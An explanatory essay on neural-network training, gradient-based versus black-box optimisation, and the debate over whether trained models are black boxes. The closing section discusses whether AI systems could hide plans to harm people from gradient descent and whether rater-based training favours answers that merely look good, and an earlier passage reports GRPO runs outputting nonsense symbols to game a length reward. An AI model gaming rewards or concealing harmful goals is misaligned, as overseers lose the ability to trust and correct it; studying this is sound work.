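# Black-box optimisation of learned models and the limits of explaining their failures

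## How training sets a model's parameters

Most artificial intelligence today runs on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers write the code that does the arithmetic, but a training procedure sets the values. It starts with random values and repeatedly changes them to improve a score on examples. So when a trained network fails, for example by citing a court case that never took place, engineers have no blueprint in which to look up the faulty part. Researchers disagree about how fully they can explain such failures, and much of the disagreement is about what training does to the values and what records it leaves.

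### Networks, parameters and activations

A network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total. The result goes to units in the next layer. One common function keeps positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. For example, if a unit with weights 2 and −4 uses this function and receives the inputs 3 and 1, its total is 6 − 4 = 2 and it outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 1, its total is −2 and it outputs 0.

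The weights here are parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. (Networks have a few other parameters too, but most people call them all "weights".) The outputs 2 and 0 are activations, the values that internal units take for a particular input. After training, the parameters stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

A language model is a network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nearly all current language models are transformers. They use an "attention" step, which also has learned weights, to let the calculation at one token draw on the tokens before it. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is small by today's standards, with 16 billion parameters, of which it uses 2.8 billion to process any one token.

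### Loss and gradient descent

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network does on its training task, and training is the process of lowering it. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token in the text. Trott's essay *How a model got its weights* uses the phrase "I like my coffee with cream and", which "sugar" might well complete. If "sugar" does come next and the model gave it a probability of one half, the loss at that position is about 0.7. With a probability of one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. Developers average the loss over many positions.

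To lower the loss, the procedure needs a direction for every parameter. The gradient supplies it. This is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone rises slightly. Gradient descent then applies the same small correction everywhere:

new value = old value − learning rate × gradient entry

The learning rate, a number the developers choose, sets the size of each step. After each step, the procedure computes a new gradient before taking the next one.

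### Two parameters by hand

A model with only two parameters, w1 and w2, might predict w1 × w2 × x. Its single training example has x = 1 and a target of 6, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and target. If training starts at w1 = 1 and w2 = 2, the model predicts 2, which is 4 below the target, so the loss is 16.

Backpropagation is the method that computes the gradient, and it works from the loss back towards the input:

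1. The loss changes with the prediction at a rate of 2 × (2 − 6) = −8.
2. The prediction is w2 times the first layer's activation, w1 × x, which is 1. The gradient entry for w2 is therefore −8 × 1 = −8.
3. The prediction changes with that activation at a rate of w2 = 2, so the loss changes with the activation at −8 × 2 = −16. Since x = 1, the entry for w1 is also −16.

Both entries of the gradient are negative, so raising either parameter lowers the loss. At a learning rate of 0.05, w1 goes up by 0.8 and w2 by 0.4. The new prediction is 1.8 × 2.4 = 4.32, and the squared error drops to about 2.82. Two more steps bring it close to zero.

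| Steps taken | w1 | w2 | Prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 5.95 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 2.22 | 2.71 | 6.01 | 0.0001 |

Steps have to be small because the gradient describes the slope only at the current point. At a learning rate of 0.2, the first step would overshoot to w1 = 4.2 and w2 = 3.6, giving a prediction of 15.12 and a squared error of about 83.

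The calculation above used the figure −8 twice and computed it once. In a large network this kind of reuse is what makes training affordable. One pass forwards and one pass backwards give the gradient entry for every parameter, at a few times the cost of a single prediction. Nudging 16 billion parameters one at a time, and measuring the loss after each nudge, would take 16 billion predictions for a single step. (Some methods do manage without derivatives, using only the scores of the versions they try, but developers rarely train large networks that way.)

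The procedure settles on 2.21 and 2.71, but every pair of parameters whose product is 6 fits the example perfectly, including 1 and 6, 2 and 3, 0.5 and 12, and −2 and −3. The pair that training reaches depends on the starting values. From w1 = 2 and w2 = 1, the same steps lead to 2.71 and 2.21. From −1 and −2, they lead to two negative values. If both parameters start at zero, neither changes, because the gradient entry for each contains the other as a factor.

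The little model is the smallest case of what theorists call a deep linear network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) notes that such networks share many behaviours with full-sized ones, including a strong dependence on the starting point. The scale of a network's output also affects training. The paper repeats an experiment in which a 200-unit network learns to imitate a smaller one, once with its output multiplied by 0.1 and once by 30. With the small multiplier, the weights move far and gather around the directions that the smaller network uses. With the large one, they hardly move, but the loss still falls.

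Since the starting values are random, two runs of the same code on the same data can finish with different parameters. A random seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so developers can repeat a run exactly or change only the seed. Trott describes PolyPythia, a family of models trained on the same data in the same order from different starting values. The models' predictions became similar early in training, then diverged, then slowly converged again, and this second convergence was weaker in the smaller models.

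In the two-parameter case, all the good pairs compute 6x, so the choice among them doesn't affect the output. But one training example is not enough to determine whether 6x is the right function. If the data came from x + 5, the model is correct at x = 1, where it was trained, but gives 12 instead of 7 at x = 2. A distribution shift is a difference like this between the inputs a model was trained on and those it is later given.

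### How developers train a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the parameters the previous stage produced. Liu and colleagues' model, Instella-MoE, is a convenient example because they published the data, settings and results of every stage.

Pre-training comes first and takes nearly all the computation. Instella-MoE was pre-trained to predict the next token over 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics, code and science. Each update used a batch of 4,096 passages of 4,096 tokens, so there were roughly 420,000 updates. The updates used AdamW, a refinement of gradient descent that adapts the step for each parameter to its recent gradients. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary of 128,896 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. Instella-MoE's loss fell steeply at first, then slowly, to roughly 1.7, which is the loss of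 a model that gives the correct token a probability of 18 percent every time.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters partway through training, which lets researchers see how a model changes as it learns. Trott describes how Tyler Chang and co-authors compared successive checkpoints of small language models with simple tables of word statistics. Early checkpoints made predictions much like those of a table of single-token frequencies. Later ones came closest to tables of two-token sequences, then three, four and five. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call finished models snapshots of a process that unfolds over time. As a practical reason to study earlier snapshots, they cite work in which a large model's own intermediate checkpoints were better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting which passages it would end up memorising.

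A pre-trained model continues text, which is different from answering a question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on requests paired with good answers, using the same next-token loss as in pre-training. Liu and colleagues used about 2.9 million such pairs for Instella-MoE. They then trained it on 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers to the same request, with a loss that falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

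Reinforcement learning does not use example answers. The language model writes its own answers, these are scored, and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Liu and colleagues used 29,800 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a limit on length. At each of 1,400 steps, the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts. The update made an answer more probable if it scored better than the others to the same prompt, and less probable if it scored worse. A last stage trained the model to match this new version on instruction-following and the older version on everything else, so that it would keep its other skills.

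### What developers know and what they do not

The people who train a model can know a great deal about the process. They wrote the code, chose the training objective and assembled the data, and they can read every weight and record every activation for any input. Simon and colleagues write, "Nothing about the learning process is hidden." Some developers share nearly all of this information. For its Olmo 3 models, the Allen Institute for AI released the data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints of every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pre-training and the stages closest to it took about 47 days, and the remaining stages another nine, on a cluster of 1,024 processors. Many commercial developers publish far less, though they presumably keep similar records in-house.

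None of these records shows which computation the weights carry out. OpenAI, itself a developer, acknowledges this in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025): "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the available measurements to a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron, but says they still do not let anyone predict how a model will respond to a new prompt. Simon and colleagues argue that the equations are all available but are hard to follow because they involve billions of interacting parameters.

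Liu and colleagues found and fixed the cause of a training problem in Instella-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, without learning what any of its experts does. In most layers the model has 64 blocks of units, called experts, and a learned router sends each token to six of them. They chose the number of experts, but training determined what each one does. They can still measure the routing exactly, which helped when preference training at first made the model less accurate. They suspected a mechanism that spreads tokens evenly among the experts. The top-ranked expert changed for 54 percent of tokens during this stage with the mechanism on, but for only 5 percent with it off, and the model then kept its accuracy.

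Liu and colleagues used test scores to guide much of the rest of the training, which they could do without knowing which parameters the model uses for arithmetic. Training on long documents cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.1 to 62.8. They then tried further training on four mixtures of text and kept the one that did best on mathematics and code. This raised the score to 81.5 but made the model somewhat worse at handling long documents. At another point they trained three variants of the model and averaged each parameter across them. The averaged model scored 80.9 over a dozen tests, against 79.7 for the best variant.

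In ordinary software, a programmer can usually trace an error to the rule that caused it. Suppose a shop's website charges for delivery on an order that should have been delivered free. A programmer searches the source code for the delivery rule and finds a line that compares the order total with a threshold. The line has a name attached, perhaps a comment, and usually a record of who wrote it and why. The programmer may find that the line tests for "more than 50" instead of "50 or more", and correct it. A network that had learned delivery charges from past orders would contain no such line. Its behaviour near the threshold might depend on thousands of weights, each of which also affects other orders.

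Interpretability is the study of how a trained network produces its outputs, based on its weights and activations. The closest task in ordinary software is reverse-engineering a compiled program whose source code has been lost. Engineers doing that know that a person wrote each part for some purpose, but interpretability researchers cannot assume this, since a network's parts may not divide along lines a person would have chosen.

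## Optimising with and without gradients

Black-box optimisation improves a system using only the scores of the versions tried. The optimiser proposes a set of parameter values, θ, gets back one number, F(θ), and chooses its next proposal from the scores so far. It receives no derivatives and doesn't need to know the architecture. White-box optimisation uses derivatives computed through the system's internal parts. Gradient descent with backpropagation is an example, and it needs a complete formula for the calculation that leads from the parameters to the loss.

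Both terms describe the optimiser's access, which is a separate matter from what people understand. A baker who varies the oven temperature and tastes the bread is doing black-box optimisation, even if she knows the chemistry of baking. Engineers who train a network by backpropagation have every derivative and may still have little idea how the network works. (Some writers argue that white-box access makes AI systems controllable, a claim that belongs with the next section.)

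### One mutation and one gradient

The simplest black-box method is mutate-and-keep search:

1. Measure the loss of the current parameters.
2. Add a small random number to every parameter.
3. Measure the loss of the changed version.
4. Keep the changed version if its loss is no higher. Otherwise go back to the old one. Repeat from step 2.

The two-parameter model from the previous section predicts w1 × w2 × x, with a target of 6 at x = 1. At w1 = 1 and w2 = 2 its loss is 16. Suppose the random numbers are +0.1 and −0.05. The new values are 1.1 and 1.95, the prediction is 2.145 and the loss is 14.86, so the search keeps the change. Lowering w2 on its own would have raised the loss, but the search kept it because raising w1 reduced the loss by more.

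This trial shows only that the loss falls by 1.14 when w1 rises by 0.1 and w2 falls by 0.05. If g1 and g2 are the two gradient entries, then 0.1 × g1 − 0.05 × g2 is roughly −1.14. The true entries, −16 and −8, give −1.2 because the loss curves slightly, but −11.4 and 0, or 0 and 22.8, also fit. Estimating both entries takes a second mutation in another direction. A larger model needs about one mutation per parameter, whereas a single backward pass computes the whole gradient.

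The search can make progress without the whole gradient. Wherever the gradient is nonzero, about half of all tiny mutations lower the loss, since reversing a step that raises the loss gives one that lowers it. But in a large model, the loss barely changes in nearly every random direction. A random step's component along the gradient is typically about 1/√d of the step's length, where d is the number of parameters. For 16 billion parameters, that is roughly one part in 126,000.

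Testing a mutation measures the loss at the point where the step lands, which is one advantage over computing a gradient. Gradient descent cannot leave the point where both parameters are zero, because the gradient there is zero, even though the loss is 36. Mutate-and-keep search can leave it, since a mutation to 0.5 and 0.5 gives a prediction of 0.25 and lowers the loss to 33.06.

### Evolution strategies

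Mutate-and-keep search makes little use of its failures. Evolution strategies, a family of methods that date from the 1960s, use the score of every version, good or bad. Here F is a score to raise, such as the negative of the loss. At each step the procedure draws N lists of random numbers, ε₁ to ε_N, with one number per parameter from a bell curve centred on zero. It scales each list by a small number σ, adds it to the current parameters and scores the resulting version. Then it computes

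estimated gradient = (1/Nσ) × Σ F(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

and moves the parameters a little way in that direction. In words, it averages the random lists, giving more weight to those that scored well.

This average points uphill because it approximates the gradient when σ is small. The score F(θ + σε) is then close to F(θ) + σ × (g·ε), where g is the true gradient and g·ε is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The formula multiplies this by ε. The part F(θ) × ε averages to zero because each random number in ε averages to zero. In the other part, the entry for a given parameter is σ times a sum. One term of that sum is the parameter's gradient entry times the square of its own random number, which averages to one. The other terms contain products of two different random numbers, which average to zero. The average is therefore about σ times the parameter's gradient entry, and the formula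 divides by σ.

The table shows it applied to the two-parameter model with σ = 0.1. The random numbers are +1 or −1 instead of draws from a normal distribution, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Random numbers | w1 | w2 | Prediction | Score (negative loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 2.31 | −13.62 |
| −1, −1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.71 | −18.40 |
| +1, −1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 2.09 | −15.29 |
| −1, +1 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.89 | −16.89 |

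With these scores, the formula gives estimates of 15.98 for w1 and 7.96 for w2, close to the score's true slopes of 16 and 8. Using only the top two rows gives 23.94 for both, which wrongly makes the parameters look equally important. Four versions are enough to cover every combination of signs for two parameters, but no population could cover every combination for billions of parameters, so in practice the estimate is always noisy.

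Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* that when σ is not tiny, the formula gives, on average, the exact gradient of a smoothed score, which is the average score of all the versions scattered around θ. This averaging gives a useful slope to a score that otherwise has none because it jumps between right and wrong. A high score at one isolated point adds little to the average.

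### Reinforcement learning uses both

A program that checks an answer returns a score and no derivative, so in reinforcement learning the reward is a black box to the optimiser. The language model is not. For any answer the model writes, backpropagation gives the direction in which to move every parameter to make that answer more probable. The basic update combines the two:

change in parameters = learning rate × advantage × gradient of log p(answer)

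The advantage measures how much better an answer did than others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Ba and colleagues describe as a mainstream method, takes the answer's reward, subtracts the average reward for a group of answers to the same prompt, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. GRPO applies the advantage to every token of the answer, including any correct steps in a wrong solution. It also limits how far a single update can change the probabilities.

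The reward carries no information about why an answer was good, but backpropagation computes exactly how each weight affects the probability of producing that answer again. Reinforcement learning and evolution strategies also differ in where random variation enters. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) notes that most reinforcement learning samples different answers from the same model, while evolution strategies change the parameters to get different models. The paper combines the two approaches. Several perturbed copies of a model each write an answer, a majority vote among the answers supplies the reward, and the update makes the winning answers more probable in a separate student model.

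### When random mutation amounts to gradient descent

Under certain conditions, optimisation with gradients and optimisation without them follow the same path. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (Whitelam, Selin and colleagues, 2020) proves this for a procedure similar to mutate-and-keep search. The procedure adds an independent random number, with standard deviation σ, to each parameter of a single network. If the loss does not rise, it accepts the change. If the loss rises by ΔU, it accepts the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where β is a constant and larger values make acceptance less likely. When β is infinite, the procedure rejects every change that raises the loss.

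The proof for finite β rests on pairing each mutation with its mirror image. If a small mutation ε leads uphill, then −ε leads downhill. The procedure always accepts −ε, and it accepts ε with a probability of about 1 − β × (ε·∇U), where ∇U is the gradient of the loss. The two nearly cancel, and what remains is a small average movement downhill. Averaged over all mutations, the movement per step is

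−(βσ²/2) × ∇U

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. For infinite β the average movement also points straight downhill, but its length is σ/√(2π) however steep the slope is, because the test now depends only on whether the loss rose. Around the average there is random noise. The architecture plays no part in the proof, which needs only a loss that the parameters fully determine.

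Whitelam and colleagues checked the result by simulation. They trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce a sine curve, accepting only mutations that didn't raise the loss. Individual runs fluctuated around the path of gradient descent, and the average of 1,000 runs followed it closely. In a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the weights averaged over 100 runs were almost the same as those gradient descent produced. With β set to 1,000, single runs looked little like gradient descent, and only the average matched it.

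Optimising without derivatives makes each step noisy. For the network with 7,489 parameters and infinite β, the formulas give an average downhill movement of about 0.4σ per step and a random movement about 61σ long. Training still works because the downhill movements add up while the random ones partly cancel, but it needs a great many small mutations.

The theorem is exact only as the mutation size shrinks to zero. In the simulations the match broke down for large mutations, although a network could still learn with moderately large ones by following a different path. Whitelam and colleagues also leave out populations whose members exchange information, and mutations that alter a network's architecture. With a single copy there is no recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes in sexual reproduction. Random mutations also change every weight independently, whereas the noise in ordinary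 training comes from the choice of examples in each batch and may consistently push related weights up together.

### Is gradient descent a form of selection?

If mutation and selection can imitate gradient descent, gradient descent may itself be a kind of selection. The usual test is the three conditions for evolution by natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: individuals in a population differ, those differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

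Gradient descent has no individuals, offspring or parents, so it does not meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) proposes a broader test for any system whose features can change. The features must vary randomly over time, some states must persist longer than others, and each state must be about as persistent as the ones just before it. He calls a process that meets these conditions cumulative selection, and shows that Lewontin's conditions follow when the system is a reproducing population.

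Arthur's main example is a combination lock with 23 lettered wheels. Someone spinning all the wheels at random once a second would need around 10²⁵ years to spell a particular phrase. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the phrase appears in about ten minutes at worst. The example uses a single lock that never reproduces. Mutate-and-keep search works in much the same way and easily meets Arthur's conditions.

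He extends the idea to neural networks trained by gradient descent. Each update changes the network's parameters. The network changes quickly when it is far from the best solution, where gradients are large, and stays roughly the same when it is close, where they are small. A small learning rate keeps the network similar from one update to the next.

The lock and the theorem of Whitelam and colleagues, which needs only one network, are both fair answers to the complaint that gradient descent has no population. A harder objection is that gradient descent never rejects anything. The lock produces wrong letters and replaces them, and mutate-and-keep search builds worse versions and discards them, but gradient descent computes one new version and moves to it without scoring any alternative. The gradient does give the direction of steepest descent, so one could reply that gradient descent chooses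 the best of all possible small steps, but the other steps are only mathematical possibilities that it never tests.

Arthur himself raises the objection that the variation has a direction. In nature, mutations arise whether or not they would help, and selection acts on them afterwards, whereas in gradient descent the gradient sets the direction of each change beforehand. He replies that selective breeding also directs variation and still satisfies Lewontin's conditions. This seems to me the weakest step in the argument, because a breeder chooses the parents but not how their offspring vary, and then has to choose again. The only comparable element of chance in gradient descent is which examples land in each batch.

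Long-lasting states also don't have to be good ones, as with the two-parameter model stuck at zero. A marble shaken in a bowl also meets Arthur's conditions, since it moves at random in small steps and spends most of its time near the bottom. We therefore learn little about training in particular by putting it in a category that also includes the marble.

The essay *Optimisation* makes a related distinction between behaviour guided by predictions and behaviour selected for its results, and allows that many cases are mixtures. Gradient descent is a mixture because each step uses a prediction of how a tiny change will affect the loss, but the procedure doesn't predict what the finished model will be like.

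So gradient descent shares with selection the gradual build-up of changes that improved a score, and lacks the trial and rejection. This makes a practical difference. Mutate-and-keep search scored the two-parameter model as a whole, so a bad change to w2 came along with a good change to w1. Gradient descent computes a separate slope for each parameter and would have raised both. It is reasonable to say that training favoured some trait, meaning that changes towards it lowered the loss. It is misleading to picture rival networks that lacked the trait and died out. (Whether human evolution is a guide to the goals of AI systems is a further question, which a later section takes up.)

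### Language models trained by evolution strategies

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned whole language models with a black-box method, which until recently few researchers had expected to work on models with billions of parameters. They used only 30 perturbed versions of the model per step, whereas earlier work had used 10,000 or more for networks with at most a few million parameters. Each version always picked its most probable token, so differences in score came only from the parameters. They then converted each score to the number of standard deviations it fell above or below the group's average, and used the results as weights when averaging the perturbations.

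Qiu and colleagues suggest that a population of 30 may be enough because only a few directions in a pre-trained model matter for a new task. Ba and colleagues likewise found that larger models need smaller populations. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pre-training a model from scratch needs large populations. Most successes so far have started from models already trained by gradient descent.

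The main test was Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression reaching a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Averaged over seven models, evolution strategies raised accuracy by 36.4 percentage points, against about 21 for GRPO. On one model with 1.5 billion parameters, Qiu and colleagues measured 37.3 percent for evolution strategies and at most 14.8 for GRPO. On the same model and task, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, measured 53.0 percent for evolution strategies and 56.4 for GRPO. They suggest that the GRPO software, the settings or the scoring may explain the difference in results. *DART-ES* (2026), which gives more weight to some problems than others, averaged 73.53 percent on school mathematics problems over five models, against 73.26 for GRPO and 72.07 for plain evolution strategies. The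 methods now look close in accuracy, and the choice of settings probably matters more than the choice of method.

The resulting models differ much more than their scores do. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained a model with about four billion parameters on four tasks in turn, once with each method. They measured how far the parameters had moved and how well the model did on two general tests not used in training.

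| After the fourth task | Starting model | Evolution strategies | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total distance the parameters moved | 0 | 173.0 | 1.84 |
| Share of parameters left almost unchanged | – | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. Most directions have no effect on the task, so the scores carry no information about them and the updates along them are pure noise. Their theory gives the squared distance as α²dT/N, where α is the learning rate (0.00075 in their experiments), d the number of parameters (about four billion), T the number of steps (100 per task) and N the population (30). This predicts a distance of about 87 after the first task and 173 after the fourth, and they measured 87.28 and 173.00. The formulas of Whitelam and colleagues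 imply the same sideways wandering, but here it is on a much larger scale.

Researchers disagree about whether the large, spread-out weight changes made by evolution strategies do harm. Abdi and colleagues trained a small model on Countdown and tracked its score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. With evolution strategies, the HellaSwag score fell by about 10 percent from its best level and kept falling after the Countdown score had levelled off, while with GRPO it held steady. They blame the weight changes. Ba and colleagues found that the gains came from a small set of the larger changes, and that most of the rest had little effect. They attribute the forgetting to overfitting on small training sets, and Abdi and colleagues did use only 200 examples per task. The distance the weights move may also be a poor measure of damage, because Hoy and colleagues found that the GRPO direction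 harmed general abilities faster than a random direction did over the same distance.

Evolution strategies and GRPO also change models' behaviour differently. Ba and colleagues sampled many answers to each question and checked whether at least one was right. After training on school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than their starting models in 15 of 18 comparisons, both with 16 answers and with 32, even though GRPO gave larger average gains than evolution strategies on a single answer. Evolution strategies improved the average with one, 16 and 32 answers. GRPO seems to concentrate a model's probability on fewer ways of answering.

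Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model only for giving answers close to the length of a short correct one. Some GRPO runs learned to output a few nonsensical symbols. With the same reward, none of the runs with evolution strategies did so. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this is because evolution strategies raise the average score of a neighbourhood of models, so a trick that works only at one exact setting adds little. GRPO also stopped producing nonsense when the penalty for straying from the original model was stronger.

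Black-box training can use less memory than gradient-based training. *DART-ES* needed 21 to 51 percent less peak memory per processor than GRPO because it stores nothing for a backward pass. Black-box training also suits rewards that gradient-based training handles awkwardly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) scores a model on how well its answer to a question matches its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, so the reward depends on both outputs. However, *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that standard evolution strategies often use a lot of processor time.

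### Thompson's evolved circuit

In all these cases, developers wrote the calculation being optimised in code. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, applied black-box optimisation to a physical object, a reconfigurable chip whose cells can perform different logic functions and connect to their neighbours in different ways. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a search for a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one. A string of 1,800 bits configured a 10 by 10 block of cells. The circuit had no clock or outside components, although each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds and the tones repeat about 100,000 times more slowly.

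Thompson's search had the features that Whitelam and colleagues left out. It kept a population of 50 bit strings. In each generation, it carried over the best string unchanged and built the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, often splicing two parents together and flipping 2.7 bits per string on average. The computer loaded every string onto the real chip, played it ten half-second bursts of tone and measured the output voltage. The score was the difference between the average outputs for the two tones.

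Earlier attempts at scoring had checked only whether the output was above or below a threshold, and they failed because small improvements did not raise the score. Thompson also had to adjust the formula so that a circuit that just passed its input to its output would score zero, because the search otherwise got stuck on such circuits.

The best of the first 50 circuits produced a constant 5 volts regardless of the tone. By generation 220, the best one was roughly copying its input. By generation 3,500, it was separating the tones almost perfectly, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks.

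Thompson then tried to find out how the circuit worked. He traced the wires and found that only about half the cells and connections could affect the output. Next, he held cells at constant values one after another and kept each one fixed if performance didn't suffer. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Thompson reports that fixing one of them badly damaged the circuit, even though no neighbouring cell used its result. He suspected that such cells acted through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. The circuit was also using its logic gates as analogue amplifiers, which the chip's designers had not intended.

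The circuits were scored on a real chip, so any physical effect that moved the output voltage could help a circuit survive, including effects that were not in the specification. Gradient descent on a designer's model of the chip could not have found these effects, because in such a model a cell with no path to the output has a derivative of exactly zero. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes a similar surprise, in which an evolved network of transistors picked up radio waves from a nearby computer and used them.

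This kind of surprise is less likely in a neural network, because its code defines the whole calculation apart from details such as rounding. But the hidden physics was only part of why Thompson struggled to explain the circuit. Although he had written the scoring formula and the search procedure, and could read all 1,800 bits of the winning string, he still had to interfere with the cells one at a time to learn which ones mattered.

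## What it means to call a trained model a black box

Thompson could read his circuit's whole configuration without knowing how it worked. People who call a neural network a black box may mean that it resembles the circuit in this way, but they may mean something else. At least four claims go by the name:

- Outsiders cannot see the weights.
- The optimiser that sets the weights uses only scores.
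- Nobody can say what the weights compute.
- Nobody can say why a particular output occurred.

"Black box" means different things in different fields. In software security, a black-box tester doesn't have the program's source code and can only send inputs and look at outputs. In optimisation, a black-box method works without derivatives. Interpretability researchers usually mean that nobody understands the weights or the outputs.

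Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false. The table compares two kinds of language model with a mouse's brain and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. People using a model behind an interface can only send it text and read the reply. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

| | Model behind an interface | Open-weight model | Mouse brain | Linux kernel |
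|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see the insides? | No | Yes | A small part at a time | Yes |
| Can an optimiser use more than scores? | The developer's can, a customer's usually cannot | Yes | Not an animal trainer's | People write the code, so there is no optimiser |
| Can anyone say what the parts compute? | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Can anyone say why one output occurred? | Rarely in detail | Rarely in detail | Rarely in detail | Usually |

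The two language models differ only in the top half of the table. Trott points out in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* that OpenAI's staff presumably know ChatGPT's weights and training details, even if no single person knows all of them. If OpenAI published the weights, outsiders could compute gradients and record activations, but they would have the same difficulty as the staff in working out what the weights do. A model can also be partly open, since a developer can publish the weights and keep the training data private.

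A mouse is hard to study for a more basic reason. Even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to record and control them all at once, as Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, notes, and nobody could run gradient descent on its brain. A trainer who gives the mouse food for pressing a lever is supplying a score from outside. (The brain itself adjusts its connections in response to the food, so the answer in the table would be different if the brain counted as the optimiser.)

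Programmers wrote the kernel, and Byrnes says the people who work on it can often explain a reliable behaviour within minutes. Some bugs take person-years to understand, but he thinks they make good stories partly because they are rare.

An open-weight model is as easy to read and copy as an operating system kernel, but explaining its behaviour is much more like explaining a mouse's. *Glass box learners want to be black box* attributes this difficulty to training, which turns a raw transformer into a language model, a highly complicated object. The essay adds that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. The weights of a network that packs its knowledge very tightly could therefore look like noise to people and still work on the right machine.

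### The white-box argument

In 2023 Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Belrose was head of interpretability at EleutherAI, a research group, so she was well aware of how little anyone understood about the insides of language models. She and Pope nevertheless called AIs white boxes. With some points from an essay that Belrose had written a little earlier, their argument goes roughly like this:

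1. Developers can read and change everything inside a neural network at almost no cost.
2. Backpropagation can therefore compute how to change every weight so as to improve the network on any measure the developers choose.
3. A secret plan to harm people would occupy circuitry that could be improving the network's score, so gradient descent would tend to dismantle it.
4. Parents have no such access to their children's brains, yet most children grow up reasonably kind. Developers have far more control, so they should find AIs easier to shape.

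Byrnes had already disputed Belrose's claim that people could analyse and change neural networks with almost no effort. He compared this to walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money. Picking up the suitcase would be easy, but you have to know it is there. He said interpretability researchers spent months working out what tiny parts of outdated models were doing.

Byrnes also asked how a software engineer would describe an enormous compiled program with no source code. He expected most engineers to call it closer to a black box, although they could inspect every bit. Belrose replied that a network differs from such a program because it has useful derivatives, which let her retrain it to do many different things. Byrnes answered that how easy a system is to change has little to do with how easy it is to understand. Nobody can adjust a simple thermostat with a broken dial,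 but anyone can learn how it works in half a minute, while a box covered in knobs might be very adjustable and completely mysterious.

The thermostat example seems a good reply to the claim about analysis, but it doesn't address the claim about retraining. Developers have the gradient for every weight, and a mouse trainer has nothing like it. But how much the gradient helps depends on the loss or reward they supply. *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* accepts that gradient descent will reach a low loss but doubts that developers can write a loss that captures what people value. In a comment on Byrnes's post, the AI safety researcher Sam Marks agreed that white-box access is a real advantage, but worried that if people rate the outputs, training may favour answers that look good to the raters over answers that are good.

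The claim about secret plans depends on whether the plan affects the score. The two-parameter model from earlier sections can show how training might leave something unchanged. Suppose the model has one more unit, which outputs x − 5 when x is above 5 and zero otherwise. The model multiplies this output by a third weight, w3, and adds the result to its prediction. At the only training example, x = 1, the new unit outputs zero, so the gradient entry for w3 is also zero. If w3 starts at 4, it is still 4 when training ends, and the model predicts 60 at x = 8, although w1 × w2 × x alone gives 48.

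Pope and Belrose would expect this to be rare in a real network. Few weights stay idle across trillions of tokens, and training could put an idle weight to use as soon as some example gave it a gradient. Many training procedures also shrink weights a little at every step, which would slowly erase an idle one. Belrose had argued that gradient descent strongly favours the simplest solution that scores well, and a murder plot adds unnecessary complexity. Marks also thought that gradients probably make it harder for a network to keep computations that don't help its score.

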